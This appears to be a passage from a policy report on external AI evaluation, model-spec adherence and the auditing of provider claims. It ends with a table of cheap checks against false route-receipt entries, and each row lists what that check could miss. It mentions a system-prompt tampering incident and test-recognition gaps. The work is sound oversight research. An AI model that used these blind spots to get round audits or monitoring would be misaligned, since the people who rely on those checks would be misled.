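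Confidential inspection keeps the secrets inside the company, as METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports did, but the public then depends on what the inspector may publish. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes publication terms that vary widely. Some evaluators may publish without approval once the model is out, if they tested the released version, while others need the company's review first. OpenAI has the final say over what its system cards include from an evaluator's report.

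Inspectors also need to keep secrets, because a provider that learns the test questions can prepare for them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that people can't fully trust an evaluation unless both the evaluator's methods and the provider's model are protected. This problem arose with Fable 5, because Anthropic required users to let it keep their prompts and the answers for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on those terms.

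An inspector can also examine whether a provider follows its own rules of behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic publish such rules in documents called model specs. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, proposes that developers publish evidence that their models keep to them:

- For every rule in the spec, the system card gives a test result or explains why there isn't one.
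- The developer keeps publishing results after release.
- It lists serious violations in one place, with the cause and the repair.
- It describes its internal process, including who is responsible and how it protects the system prompt from unauthorised changes.

Chan suggests that developers could eventually use attestation to prove that the system prompt in use matches the published one. One reason to want such proof is that an unauthorised change to the system prompt led Grok to make antisemitic comments in July 2025. xAI's risk framework from August 2025 still described no measures against such changes.

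Chan acknowledges three weaknesses. A developer could misreport its results, outsiders may not know whether 98% adherence is much better than 95%, and developers might write vaguer rules so that they are easier to keep. An inspector could check for misreporting by rerunning a sample of the tests, but that would not solve the other two problems.

### The cheapest check for each entry

The table lists the cheapest check likely to catch a false entry in a route receipt, by type of entry. None of these papers tested the checks suggested for capacity tier and region. Timing responses should catch a false tier because customers pay for speed, but it wouldn't catch a false region because a model takes much longer to write an answer than a signal takes to cross an ocean.

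| Entry | Cheapest useful check | Cost | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version of an open model | Compare answers with those from the published weights | Often under a dollar in fees, plus computing time | Rare substitutions, or a very similar model |
| Version of a closed model, from a reseller | Compare answers with those from the developer's own service | A batch of test requests | A reseller that recognises the test |
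| Version of a closed model, from its developer | Attestation of a program that an auditor has approved | About 1% to 3% of throughput, plus the audit | Anything outside the protected area |
| Capacity tier | Time the same prompts at both tiers, at several times of day | A batch of test requests | Occasional downgrades |
| Safety action | An auditor compares random receipts with the classifier's log | The auditor's time | A log that is also false, unless secure hardware writes it |
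| Region | An auditor traces random requests to the servers that handled them | The auditor's time | Copies of the data sent elsewhere |
| Tokens billed, visible text | Recount the text with a public tokenizer | Almost nothing | Hidden tokens |
| Tokens billed, hidden reasoning | Secure hardware does the counting, or the provider proves the count for random requests | A few per cent of throughput, or a few cents per proof | Reasoning that is real but unnecessary |
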